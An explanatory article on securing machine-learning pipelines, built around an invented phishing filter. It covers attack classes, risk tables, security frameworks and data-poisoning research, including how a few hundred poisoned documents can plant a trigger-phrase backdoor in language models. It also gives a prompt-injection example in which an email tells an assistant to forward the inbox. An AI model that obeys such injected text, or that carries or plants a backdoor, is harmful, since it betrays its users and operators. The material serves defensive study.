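# MLOps and AIOps as security practice across the life cycle of machine-learning systems

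## What MLOps and AIOps are, and how machine-learning systems are attacked

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of building, releasing, monitoring and retraining machine-learning models through a controlled, repeatable sequence of steps called a pipeline. AIOps usually means using artificial intelligence to run IT systems, for which it detects, diagnoses and sometimes repairs faults in servers and networks. Both matter to security. A model in daily use depends on data, code and machines that keep changing. An attacker can attack any of these or, without changing them, feed the model inputs that it gets wrong.

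The example here is an invented mail filter, a classifier that scores 1,000,000 email messages a day for signs of phishing (mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money). Its operators retrain it every week, partly on messages that users have reported.

### From DevOps to MLOps

MLOps descends from DevOps, an approach to software that *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2022) dates to 2008 or 2009. Before DevOps, one team typically wrote a program and another ran it, and problems went unresolved when neither team took responsibility for them. DevOps made the teams share responsibility and automated much of their work. In continuous integration, a server builds and tests every change soon after a developer submits it. In continuous delivery, the same automated system packages the tested change and prepares it for release. Teams release small changes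 often, which makes a bad one easier to find and reverse.

Some of the assumptions behind this don't hold for machine learning. An ordinary program's behaviour comes from its code, but a model's also depends on its training data, so identical code can produce quite different models. A model can also get worse without being changed. A phishing filter, for example, starts to miss messages when phishers change their wording. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, says models can decay in more ways than conventional software. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) says MLOps first appeared in 2015 as a response to such problems.

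MLOps extends the DevOps practice of keeping every version of the code to the data and the model. The pipeline that Kreuzberger and colleagues describe logs each training job's date, duration, parameters and resulting performance, along with the exact data and code used. The mail filter's operators can then find out which user reports were used to train this week's model, and go back to last week's if they find a problem.

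Continuous training is the one practice MLOps adds that has no counterpart in DevOps. The pipeline retrains the model on a schedule, on demand, when new data arrive, when performance drops, or when the incoming data start to look different. The team therefore deploys a pipeline that trains and releases models, rather than deploying a model directly.

The mail filter's operators also have to monitor the model's predictions, not just the servers. A conventional service is healthy if it is up and answers quickly, but the filter can answer every request within milliseconds and still be wrong about most of them.

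Good records make it possible for defenders to trace an attack and undo it, but continuous training gives the public an ongoing way to influence the model. For example, if a message filter is retrained each week on user reports, anyone who can report a message as safe or dangerous can slightly influence the next version.

MLOps does not yet have a settled definition. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) sorts existing definitions into eight types, including MLOps as DevOps extended to machine learning and MLOps as a culture of collaboration between teams. Practice also varies. Google Cloud describes a "level 0", common among businesses new to machine learning, where data scientists do every step by hand and release a new model a couple of times a year. At level 1 the team automates the training pipeline, and at level 2 it also automates the building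 and testing of the pipeline's own code. A filter that is automatically retrained every week is at level 1 or above.

### The stages and what each one produces

Sources divide the life cycle differently. Google Cloud lists eight steps, while *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has nine stages because it counts continuous integration and continuous delivery separately. Seven stages are enough to show where the security work happens. Each produces at least one artefact, meaning anything the pipeline stores or passes on.

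| Stage | What happens to the mail filter | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team decides what the filter must catch, how many false alarms users will bear and who might attack it | Requirements and a threat model |
| Data curation | Engineers collect, clean and label messages, then split them into training, validation and test sets | A versioned dataset |
| Training | An algorithm fits the model to the training set | A model file, with a record of the data, code and settings behind it |
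| Test | The team measures the model on messages it has not seen and compares it with the one in service | A test report |
| Deployment | The pipeline installs the approved model behind the mail server | A running prediction service and its configuration |
| Monitoring | Software tracks scores, errors and shifts in the incoming mail | Logs, alerts and sometimes a trigger for retraining |
| Retraining | The pipeline repeats curation, training and test with new mail and user reports | A new model version |

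The last row leads back to training. In Kreuzberger and colleagues' architecture, when a monitoring component detects that accuracy has fallen below a threshold or that the data has shifted, it notifies a scheduler, which automatically starts the training pipeline.

Each artefact is an input to later work, so a fault in one can affect everything built from it. A mislabelled dataset produces a bad model, and if the test set contains the same mislabelling, the model will still test well. Handovers are also weak points. Someone who can swap the model file between testing and deployment can make the test report worthless without altering the report. Provenance, the record of where an artefact came from and what was done to it, is therefore very important to security.

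### Two meanings of AIOps

The term AIOps has a separate origin. Splunk, which sells AIOps tools, traces it to 2016, when the research firm Gartner shortened "algorithmic IT operations". Within a year or so, Gartner was using it to mean "artificial intelligence for IT operations". The older meaning was still in use in April 2017, when Gartner (2017) described AIOps as the broader trend that grew out of IT operations analytics, the use of big data to troubleshoot computer systems. On this account, AIOps platforms take in data from any monitoring tool, process the stream of events and pass the results to service desks and automation software. Colin Fletcher, a research director at Gartner, told the trade site APMdigest in its *Q&A* that companies were already getting value from several uses, including correlating events to reduce redundant alerts and help staff diagnose problems faster.

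The research literature mostly uses this meaning. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers for *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* and defined AIOps as machine learning applied to operational data to detect, diagnose and resolve faults in real time. They excluded works that stretch the term to mean "Ops for AI".

Such works also come from industry. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, from the French defence and aerospace group Thales, acknowledges in a footnote that AIOps often refers to AI for IT operations, but defines it as DevOps adapted to AI systems of every sort. Thales had good reason to want a broader term than MLOps, which covers only machine learning, because it also builds systems that use symbolic AI (rules and logic written by people) or combine it with machine learning.

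EC-Council's *AI Operations Foundations*, a white paper from a cybersecurity training body, uses "AI Ops", with a space, to mean the people, processes and platforms that run AI systems in production. Its comparison table assigns training pipelines and model registries to MLOps, assigns drift alerts and incident playbooks to AI Ops, and lists "AIOps (Classic)" separately. The terms "AI Ops" and "AIOps" differ only by a space, so they are easy to confuse.

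MLOps is the practice of operating AI systems, while AIOps uses AI to operate other systems.

Suppose a bank has a model that flags fraudulent card payments and a pipeline that retrains the model each week. Running these is MLOps because people are operating an AI system, though Thales would call it AIOps. If the bank also uses an AI tool to sort through thousands of server alerts and group those with a common cause, that is AIOps in the usual sense, since the AI helps people operate the servers. The two practices generally track different metrics. *AIOps vs. MLOps*, by Chrystal R. China of IBM, lists uptime, response time and error rates as the typical measurements in AIOps, and accuracy, precision, recall and data drift as those in MLOps.

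An AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, can involve both AIOps and MLOps. Suppose an agent repairs the cluster of servers on which the fraud model runs. That work is AIOps. But the agent is itself an AI system, so somebody has to version its model and instructions, test it and monitor what it does. This is MLOps, or LLMOps, as Patel and colleagues call the branch that deals with large language models. Because of this overlap, an attacker who can mislead the agent, for example with a forged line in a log, may be able to disrupt the fraud model without making a payment.

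From here on, AIOps has its usual meaning unless a source plainly intends the other.

### MLSecOps

MLSecOps, which some authors call SecMLOps, is MLOps with security work built into every stage. It is modeled on DevSecOps, which arose because DevOps sped up software releases but left security as a checkpoint at the end. Attackers exploited weaknesses such as misconfigured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages. DevSecOps moved security checks earlier, into design, coding and testing, and made developers share responsibility for them.

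OpenSSF makes the same case for machine learning, with threat modelling at the planning stage and controls at each later stage. But its AI working group noticed that many of the people who build models are data scientists, who on average know less about security than software developers do, which makes the approach harder to apply. The platforms they work on also carry risks. Patel and colleagues cite research by IBM's X-Force team showing that an attacker with one valid set of credentials for a widely used service, such as Azure Machine Learning or Google Cloud Vertex AI, could poison training data and steal both data and models.

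### The main attacks

Poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It can happen during data curation and at every retraining. In one OpenSSF example, an attacker adds forged records to a spam dataset, and the resulting model classifies malicious email as safe. In another, a malicious insider changes no records but edits the configuration file that sets how much data comes from each source, shifting a balanced 50/50 split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully vetted source. The usual validation checks may find nothing because the records themselves are unchanged, but the model still gets worse.

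A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. It typically enters during training. For example, an attacker publishes altered model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on a public hub, and the mail filter's team uses them as a starting point. The finished filter then lets through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. It handles all other mail normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. OpenSSF says a backdoor can also be hidden in the automated training code, which would add it to each new model, or in the model's architecture, as extra layers that stay inactive until the trigger appears.

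In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a deployed model gets wrong, without interfering with the model's training. For example, a phisher might reword a message until the filter scores it as harmless. Patel and colleagues report a 2020 case in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked neural networks that detect machine-generated domain names, which malware uses to contact its controllers. Generic mutations of the names were enough to defeat the detectors.

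Model extraction also happens after deployment. The attacker sends a model many queries, collects the answers and trains a copy on them. Someone who can submit thousands of test messages to the mail filter and read the scores could build an imitation of it this way. The owner loses the model's value as a trade secret, and the attacker can practise evasion on the copy without being observed. Patel and colleagues mention the best-known allegation of this kind, that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with the help of unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. In related attacks, the attacker studies a model's answers to try to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

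Prompt injection also happens at deployment, and it affects applications built on large language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt. For example, a user asks an AI assistant for a summary of an email, but the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant forwards it. The mail filter is a plain classifier that takes no instructions, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, but a language model used in its place would be.

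Finally, attackers can target the pipeline's software instead of the model, at any stage. In a dependency confusion attack, for instance, the attacker publishes a malicious package with a name close to that of a company's internal package, and the build server fetches the malicious one. OpenSSF maps a well-known list of ten machine-learning threats onto its nine stages, and supply-chain attacks appear in every stage except monitoring. In the ShadowRay incident, which Patel and colleagues date to September 2023, weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and take data.

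These classes combine easily. A stolen credential is a software problem that can lead to poisoning within minutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a shared vocabulary for the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026), it covers the life-cycle stage at which an attack occurs and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge matter for any claim about safety. Adversarial vulnerability is the degree to which an attacker with stated access and effort can make a machine-learning system fail in a way that serves the attacker. A claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning unless it states the attacker's access and effort.

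### Why nobody can patch a model the way they patch a program

SQL injection is an ordinary software flaw with a long-known fix. It occurs when a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor can type part of a command and have the database run it. To fix it, a developer has the program send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This closes the hole at that spot, whatever visitors type.

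The NCSC warns that prompt injection cannot be fixed in the same way as SQL injection, although the two look alike. Defences against SQL injection depend on a clear separation between data and instructions, as ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains, and large language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. They have no separate channel for untrusted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's conclusion that the vulnerability may never be fully mitigated as a category and that defenders should concentrate on limiting its impact.

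The mail filter fails for a different reason. A software bug is a departure from what the program was supposed to do, and someone can usually trace it to a line of code. Nobody has a complete specification of phishing, which is why the team uses machine learning. The training algorithm draws a boundary between safe and dangerous messages that fits the team's examples well. Where that boundary is slightly off, the filter misclassifies messages even though no line of code is wrong. The team can add a missed message to the training set and retrain. This will probably catch that message and others like it, but it also shifts the boundary elsewhere, perhaps for the worse, and the attacker can write a different message.

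Suppose that 10,000 of the day's million messages are phishing and that the filter stops 99% of them, so 100 get through. Now suppose that an attacker has an account behind the filter, can see what arrives, and keeps rewriting a single message. If each variant has an independent 1% chance of passing, 300 variants give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Those 300 messages make up 0.03% of the day's traffic, and the attacker can send the successful version to everyone. If the team improves the filter until it stops 99.5%, the attacker needs about 600 variants for the same odds. Doubling the number of attempts needed is well worth doing, but the attack is still possible. The assumption of independence also favours the defence, since a competent attacker learns from each rejection.

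It can be hard to tell whether an attack has taken place. Thales notes that the line between safety and security blurs in AI systems, because the change in input that causes a wrong output may be malicious or may result from unexpected natural conditions. An engineer investigating a crash caused by malformed input knows where to look, but a phishing message that receives a low score may have been crafted to evade detection or may simply be unusual.

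The pipeline's software is different because its flaws are ordinary ones. A team can fix such a flaw by, for example, adding missing authentication or pinning a package to a verified version. But if an intruder altered the training data before the fix, the deployed model still carries the effect, and so may every later model trained on the same data. The team then has to find the last clean version of the dataset and retrain from it, which is possible only if it kept one.

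## Assessing the risk and setting security requirements

A team assesses risk at the design stage to decide which precautions to take, such as keeping old versions of its dataset. The assessor starts with threat modelling, which means describing the system and its use, listing what is worth attacking and how an attacker could reach it, and stating who might attack, with what access and knowledge. The assessor then estimates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do, chooses controls, and asks a named person to accept or refuse the remaining risk.

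### Describing the system

The mail filter in this invented example belongs to a company that hosts about 50,000 mailboxes for other businesses. The filter gives each incoming message a score between 0 and 1. The mail server quarantines messages that score above a threshold and delivers the rest. Users can report a delivered message as phishing, or release a quarantined one and mark it as safe, and both kinds of report go into the weekly training set. When a new model passes its tests, the pipeline puts the model file in a store, and the mail servers fetch it from there.

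A useful description also covers failure. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* suggests asking what would happen if the error rate spiked, how anyone would notice, and what the wider system would do if the model stopped working as intended. The NCSC warns that a team can't rely on the model to detect such a spike. A phishing filter scores the messages it misses as safe, so its logs look normal. The company therefore needs another way to detect missed messages, such as having analysts label a daily random sample of test accounts' mail by hand.

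The team also has to decide what the mail server does when the filter crashes. If the server delivers everything, an attacker has a reason to crash the filter.

### Assets, entry points and attackers

The filter's assets include the training messages and their labels, the model file, the threshold, the customers' mail and the pipeline's credentials. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory of assets that records how they depend on one another. These dependencies are easy to overlook. For example, the threshold is a single number in a configuration file, but changing it from 0.5 to 0.99 more or less switches off the filter without touching the model.

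*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework for securing AI-enabled systems from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, can be used to check the inventory for gaps. It divides a system into environment (networks, computers and storage), AI platform (the software), AI model and AI data. Every risk has to be dealt with in at least one of the four. A team of data scientists, for example, might list every dataset but forget the storage account that holds them, which is part of the environment.

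The entry points differ in who can use them. Anyone can send the filter a message, and any mailbox holder can submit reports. Staff and automated accounts can write to the data storage, the code and the model store, and outside suppliers provide software packages that run inside the pipeline.

The assessor can describe attackers using the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025). It classifies them by what they control (training data, labels, the model, the inputs to the deployed model, source code), by whether they can query the model, and by how much they know about the system. "Black-box" attackers know little or nothing about it, and "white-box" attackers know everything. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December.

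A phisher who rents one of the company's mailboxes can send messages to it, see which ones arrive and submit reports about them. The phisher therefore controls inputs, has query access and controls a little of the labelled training data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs, and renting a mailbox provides both. A phisher without a mailbox can send messages but cannot see which ones arrive or report them. An engineer with write access to the model store can replace the model without sending or reporting any messages.

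How much knowledge a company should assume an attacker has depends partly on what the company discloses. The NCSC points out that if a developer reveals which open model it started from, an attacker can practise on another model derived from the same one. Withholding this information takes no effort, but it can still leak, and NIST recommends white-box analysis to test a system against the worst case.

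### Listing threats with STRIDE and ATLAS

Assessors use checklists so that they don't rely only on the threats that come to mind. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a mnemonic for six kinds of threat. The assessor checks for all six in each component and each connection between components.

| STRIDE category | A question about the mail filter |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone submit reports in another user's name? |
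| Tampering | Can someone alter stored labels, the threshold or the model file? |
| Repudiation | Can an engineer change a training setting and later deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Can one customer learn about another's mail from the model? |
| Denial of service | Can a flood of huge messages stall the scoring? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can an account meant for experiments write to the model store? |

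STRIDE works well for the pipeline's software, but it rarely leads an assessor to identify evasion attacks. A phisher who rewords a message until it passes the filter is using the email entry point as intended, without altering anything the company stores or gaining extra privileges. An assessor could classify this as tampering, but would probably have to know about the attack already.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, such as reconnaissance), techniques (how they do it) and case studies. The assessor can work through the list and strike out whatever doesn't apply. For the mail filter, that includes prompt injection, because the classifier isn't a language model. The assessor should record this reason, since it will no longer hold if someone replaces the classifier with a language model.

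ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. It grades a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Users can now filter the website by these grades to separate emerging threats from mature ones (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

Kressel and colleagues note that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks and belong in the risk assessment too. For example, if the staff of one large customer routinely report newsletters as phishing, they will unintentionally damage the training data.

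### The risk table

The assessors carry three risks forward. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens in a given year, and loss is the total for that year if it does. All figures are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through user reports | 0.10 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Evasion | 0.9 | $150,000 | $135,000 |
| Takeover of the model store | 0.02 | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |

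Evasion is almost certain, but each campaign does limited damage before analysts catch it. Poisoning is rarer but worse, because the filter keeps letting the attacker's mail through until someone finds the cause. An attacker who took over the model store could use their own model to filter mail for all 50,000 mailboxes.

Dollar figures let managers compare these risks with risks outside computing. NIST encourages this in a draft guide to technology risk. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide helps organisations express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can divide resources among those risks.

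But the last column shouldn't replace the two before it. Takeover of the model store has the smallest expected loss, yet a company with $3 million in reserves could survive a bad year of evasion and might not survive a $5 million loss. Such a company could reasonably spend more on protecting the model store than the expected loss suggests.

### Whether a control pays

Suppose a service that checks reporters' histories before their reports are used for training costs $60,000 a year and halves the likelihood of poisoning. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so the service saves the company $40,000 more than it costs.

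This depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.10, which somebody guessed. If the assessors think the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30, the result looks like this:

| Likelihood without the control | Expected saving | Saving minus the $60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $20,000 | −$40,000 |
| 0.06 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 0.10 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.30 | $300,000 | $240,000 |

The break-even likelihood is the control's cost divided by the product of the loss and the fraction of the risk the control removes. Here it is $60,000 / ($2,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.06, or about once in 17 years. The assessors only have to judge whether the likelihood is above 0.06, which is easier than determining whether it is 0.08 or 0.15.

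If they can't tell even that, they can compare the two possible mistakes. Buying a control that wasn't worth it wastes at most $40,000 a year within this range, while going without one that was could cost $240,000. I.e. the company should probably buy it unless it has good grounds for thinking that poisoning is very rare. (The top of the range is also a guess, of course, and a lower one would weaken the argument.)

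The estimate that the service halves the risk is equally open to doubt. NIST says that defences against attacks on machine learning mostly lack proofs, that people adopt them because they appear to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. If the service removes only a quarter of the risk, the break-even likelihood doubles to 0.12, and at a likelihood of 0.10 the company loses $10,000 a year on the service.

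Controls also affect each other's value. Suppose a simple cap on the number of reports per mailbox costs almost nothing and halves the likelihood. The expected loss falls to $100,000, so a service that halves it again saves only $50,000, which no longer covers its cost. It therefore makes sense to evaluate the cheap controls first.

### Why the likelihoods are weak and need dates

There is no record of attacks on machine learning comparable to the decades of claims that insurers use to estimate hail damage. The ATLAS release of September 2025 contained 33 case studies, covering AI systems of every kind. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November of that year. Some of these are demonstrations by researchers and security teams, not crimes. Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed or how many systems attackers left alone, so even a complete list of known incidents wouldn't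 give a rate.

The evidence on poisoning, the filter's largest risk, shows little more than that the attack is possible. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008, which is a good reason to include poisoning in the table but doesn't help anyone choose between a likelihood of 0.02 and one of 0.30.

Better records may become available. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents involving AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. Meanwhile the company can gather some evidence itself, for example by counting how often groups of new mailboxes all vouch for the same sender.

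The other problem is that phishers, unlike hail, adapt to the defenses against them. If the company makes poisoning harder, some of them will switch to evasion. The risk in the first row of the table then falls and the risk in the second rises, although the arithmetic above treated the two as independent.

Likelihood estimates also go out of date. Takeover of the model store would probably start with an ordinary software flaw, and AI is changing how people find those. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported in August that NIST wants to modernise its National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, to embrace AI-powered vulnerability research. This plan suggests that an estimate made before AI agents could search code for flaws needs another look, although it doesn't measure how often attackers break in.

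If the likelihood of a takeover rose from 0.02 to 0.06, the expected loss would be $300,000, and the smallest risk in the table would become the largest. The likelihood could also fall, since the company can use the same kind of agent to find flaws in its own software and then fix them. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether the company patches flaws faster than attackers find them, which may change from one quarter to the next.

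Each row therefore needs the date of the estimate, the evidence behind it and the events that should trigger a new estimate. The list of threats also needs a date. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, by Vectra AI's count, 84 in November. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. ETSI requires developers and operators to revisit the threat model whenever a new or changed setting creates security risks, at any stage of the life cycle.

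### Turning a risk into a requirement

"The filter must resist poisoning" is not a requirement that anyone can test. It doesn't say how much poisoning, by whom, or what counts as resisting. A testable version might read:

> An attacker who controls 200 mailboxes, knows how the retraining works and submits reports for four weeks must not get more than 20 of 1,000 test messages from a chosen phishing campaign past the retrained filter.

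This requirement states the attacker's knowledge, effort and access (mailboxes and reports, but not code or stored data), as well as what to measure. The filter normally misses about 1% of phishing messages, and the requirement allows the attacker to at most double that rate for their own campaign. Engineers can test this by simulating the attack on a copy of the pipeline and counting the missed messages. They decide the exact limit and how often to repeat the test when they set the thresholds for release.

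The filter's accuracy has to be measured on the attacker's own campaign, because overall accuracy would hardly change if the filter learned to let through one campaign among thousands.

A second requirement could address the loss instead of the likelihood. For example, the team must be able to remove every report from a given set of mailboxes and deploy a retrained model within 24 hours. This is one way to apply ETSI's recommendation that operators be able to restore a known good state.

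Passing the first test wouldn't show that the likelihood of poisoning has fallen to 0.05, because a laboratory test can't measure how many phishers will try. It also wouldn't show whether the system could withstand an attacker with 2,000 mailboxes. If a mailbox costs $5 a month, 200 of them cost $1,000 a month, and a serious criminal group could afford ten times as many. An attack of that size remains a residual risk.

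### Who accepts the residual risk

Even if the $60,000 service works as advertised, the three expected losses still total $335,000 a year. Someone has to decide whether the company can accept that. ETSI says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

Under the US Department of Defense's tailoring guide for AI systems (DoD, 2025), an "authorizing official" must approve a system before it goes into operation. If scans find serious flaws that the team can't fix in time, the official can refuse approval, or grant it and justify the decision in a plan of action that notes the remaining risks. A decision not to monitor a system also needs a written justification.

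At the mail company, the person who accepts the risk might be the director in charge of the email service. It shouldn't be the engineer who built the filter, who has reason to judge it favorably, or a committee in which no individual has accepted the risk. The director should sign a statement that names the risks, the evidence and the date the acceptance expires.

Weekly retraining would make a formal review of every new model burdensome. According to the DoD guide, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but the team must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the official makes the final decision. The guide also calls for teams to define the conditions for retraining before the system goes into operation. The director could approve the pipeline and its tests, and review them again only when either changes or a test fails.

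One objection to this is that the director accepts risks on other people's behalf. If the $2,000,000 for poisoning covers only the company's own costs, it leaves out the money that customers lose to phishers. An assessor should add those losses to the table. ETSI partly addresses the objection by requiring developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users.

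### What five frameworks ask of an assessor

The four documents above from DoD, MITRE, the NCSC and ETSI set out rather different security practices for AI systems. NIST is preparing a fifth, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and sets priorities among them for AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

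| Document | What the assessor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DoD tailoring guide | Categorises the system by the harm from lost confidentiality, integrity or availability; tailors a set of controls; records deviations; assembles evidence for the authorizing official | Version 2, dated 14 July 2025 |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | Maps ATLAS threats to US government security controls for each of the four system elements; interviews the system's staff with prepared questions | MITRE paper of April 2025, not official policy |
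| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | Compares the organisation's security with a prioritised list of outcomes | Preliminary draft of December 2025, not final |
| *Machine learning principles*, by the NCSC | Works through questions about how the model could fail and what would follow | Guidance, explicitly not a checklist |
| EN 304 223, by ETSI | Checks the developer, the operator and whoever controls the data against numbered provisions | European Standard, adopted 8 December 2025 |

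ETSI's is the only formal standard of the five. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats, but threat modelling "should" cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. A company could therefore leave poisoning out of its threat modelling and still claim to have met every requirement in that sentence of the standard, though a separate provision says that systems "shall" withstand adversarial attacks.

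The Profile is the least settled. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The page's title reflects the same change of terminology from AI to SI. People at a January workshop had already raised the issue of the Profile's stability over time, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

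MITRE's SAFE-AI may be a stopgap. Kressel and colleagues wrote it because NIST had not adapted its catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST is now developing these adaptations, called overlays, and once they are final, assessors will have less need for SAFE-AI's mapping.

The mail company can reasonably use ETSI's provisions as its list of obligations, but the NCSC's questions are a better guide to thinking about the filter itself. The DoD guide binds only systems that the department or its contractors operate, but any company can copy the idea of having one official who must approve or reject a system. Legal duties also apply, as does the policy JSP 936 for British defence systems.

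None of the five supplies a likelihood for the risk table or specifies how much evidence is enough. The DoD guide states that the second question has no single answer yet. It tells data scientists to work out with the authorizing official exactly what each checkpoint must verify before a model can move to the next stage.

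## Curating the data and resisting poisoning

Poisoning through user reports, which causes the mail filter's largest expected loss, begins during data curation. Suppose each week's retraining set contains 1,000,000 messages. Analysts or automatic rules label 980,000 of them, which come from the company's own mail and a purchased collection of known phishing. The other 20,000 are user reports.

The team can do a lot to protect this set, but each control stops only certain attacks.

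### Choosing sources and recording provenance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on AI data security. NSA (2025) advises organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to log the data's path through the system. The log should be signed and append-only, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed.

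The log might record each message in the mail filter's training set with its source, its arrival time, the account that reported it, its label, who assigned the label and any later changes. Once analysts know that an account is malicious, they can use the log to find everything it contributed, though the log doesn't stop anyone from submitting a false report.

A data source can also be compromised after the team has chosen it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets so large that their publishers distributed only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user had to download the images. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions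 of images.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these images, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

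Carlini and colleagues described another attack for sources that the attacker can alter only briefly. Wikipedia released copies of itself on a known schedule and copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could vandalise an article just before it was copied. The released copy would keep the change even after editors reverted it. Without editing any articles, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

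The mail company could also wait, say, a week before training on user reports. This would give analysts time to notice malicious accounts, but the filter would learn about new phishing a week later.

### Hashes, signatures and write access

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a team can check that a file is still the same by comparing its current hash with one recorded earlier. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset publishers list a hash for every image and that users discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, provided the images were good when the publisher computed the hashes.

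Rejecting every image that no longer matches the original can discard usable data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images, although images often change for harmless reasons such as resizing.

The mail company's stored snapshots have no legitimate reason to change, so checking them takes little effort. But if an intruder can alter both a snapshot and its recorded hash, the two will still match. A digital signature makes this harder because the intruder would also have to steal the private key used for signing. NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that a training run stop if the database fails its certificate check. The team should also sign the configuration that sets how much data comes from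 each source, since the insider in OpenSSF's example did damage by changing only that. Model files need signatures for the same reason.

Hashes and signatures can't show whether the data were good when they arrived. If a snapshot already contains 200 false reports when the team signs it, the signature protects those reports from tampering along with the rest of the data.

Access control limits who can tamper with the stored data. For example, the collection service might be able to add messages but not edit them, data scientists might have read-only access, and any change to an existing label might need a second person's approval. Under these rules, someone who steals a data scientist's password can't alter the training set. The rules don't stop a phisher with a rented mailbox, because any customer can submit reports.

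### How few poisoned examples are enough

The harm that 200 false reports can do depends on how much poisoned data a model can tolerate. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger training sets were safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and the larger ones generally trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter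 model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. This undermines a recommendation in the joint guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison.

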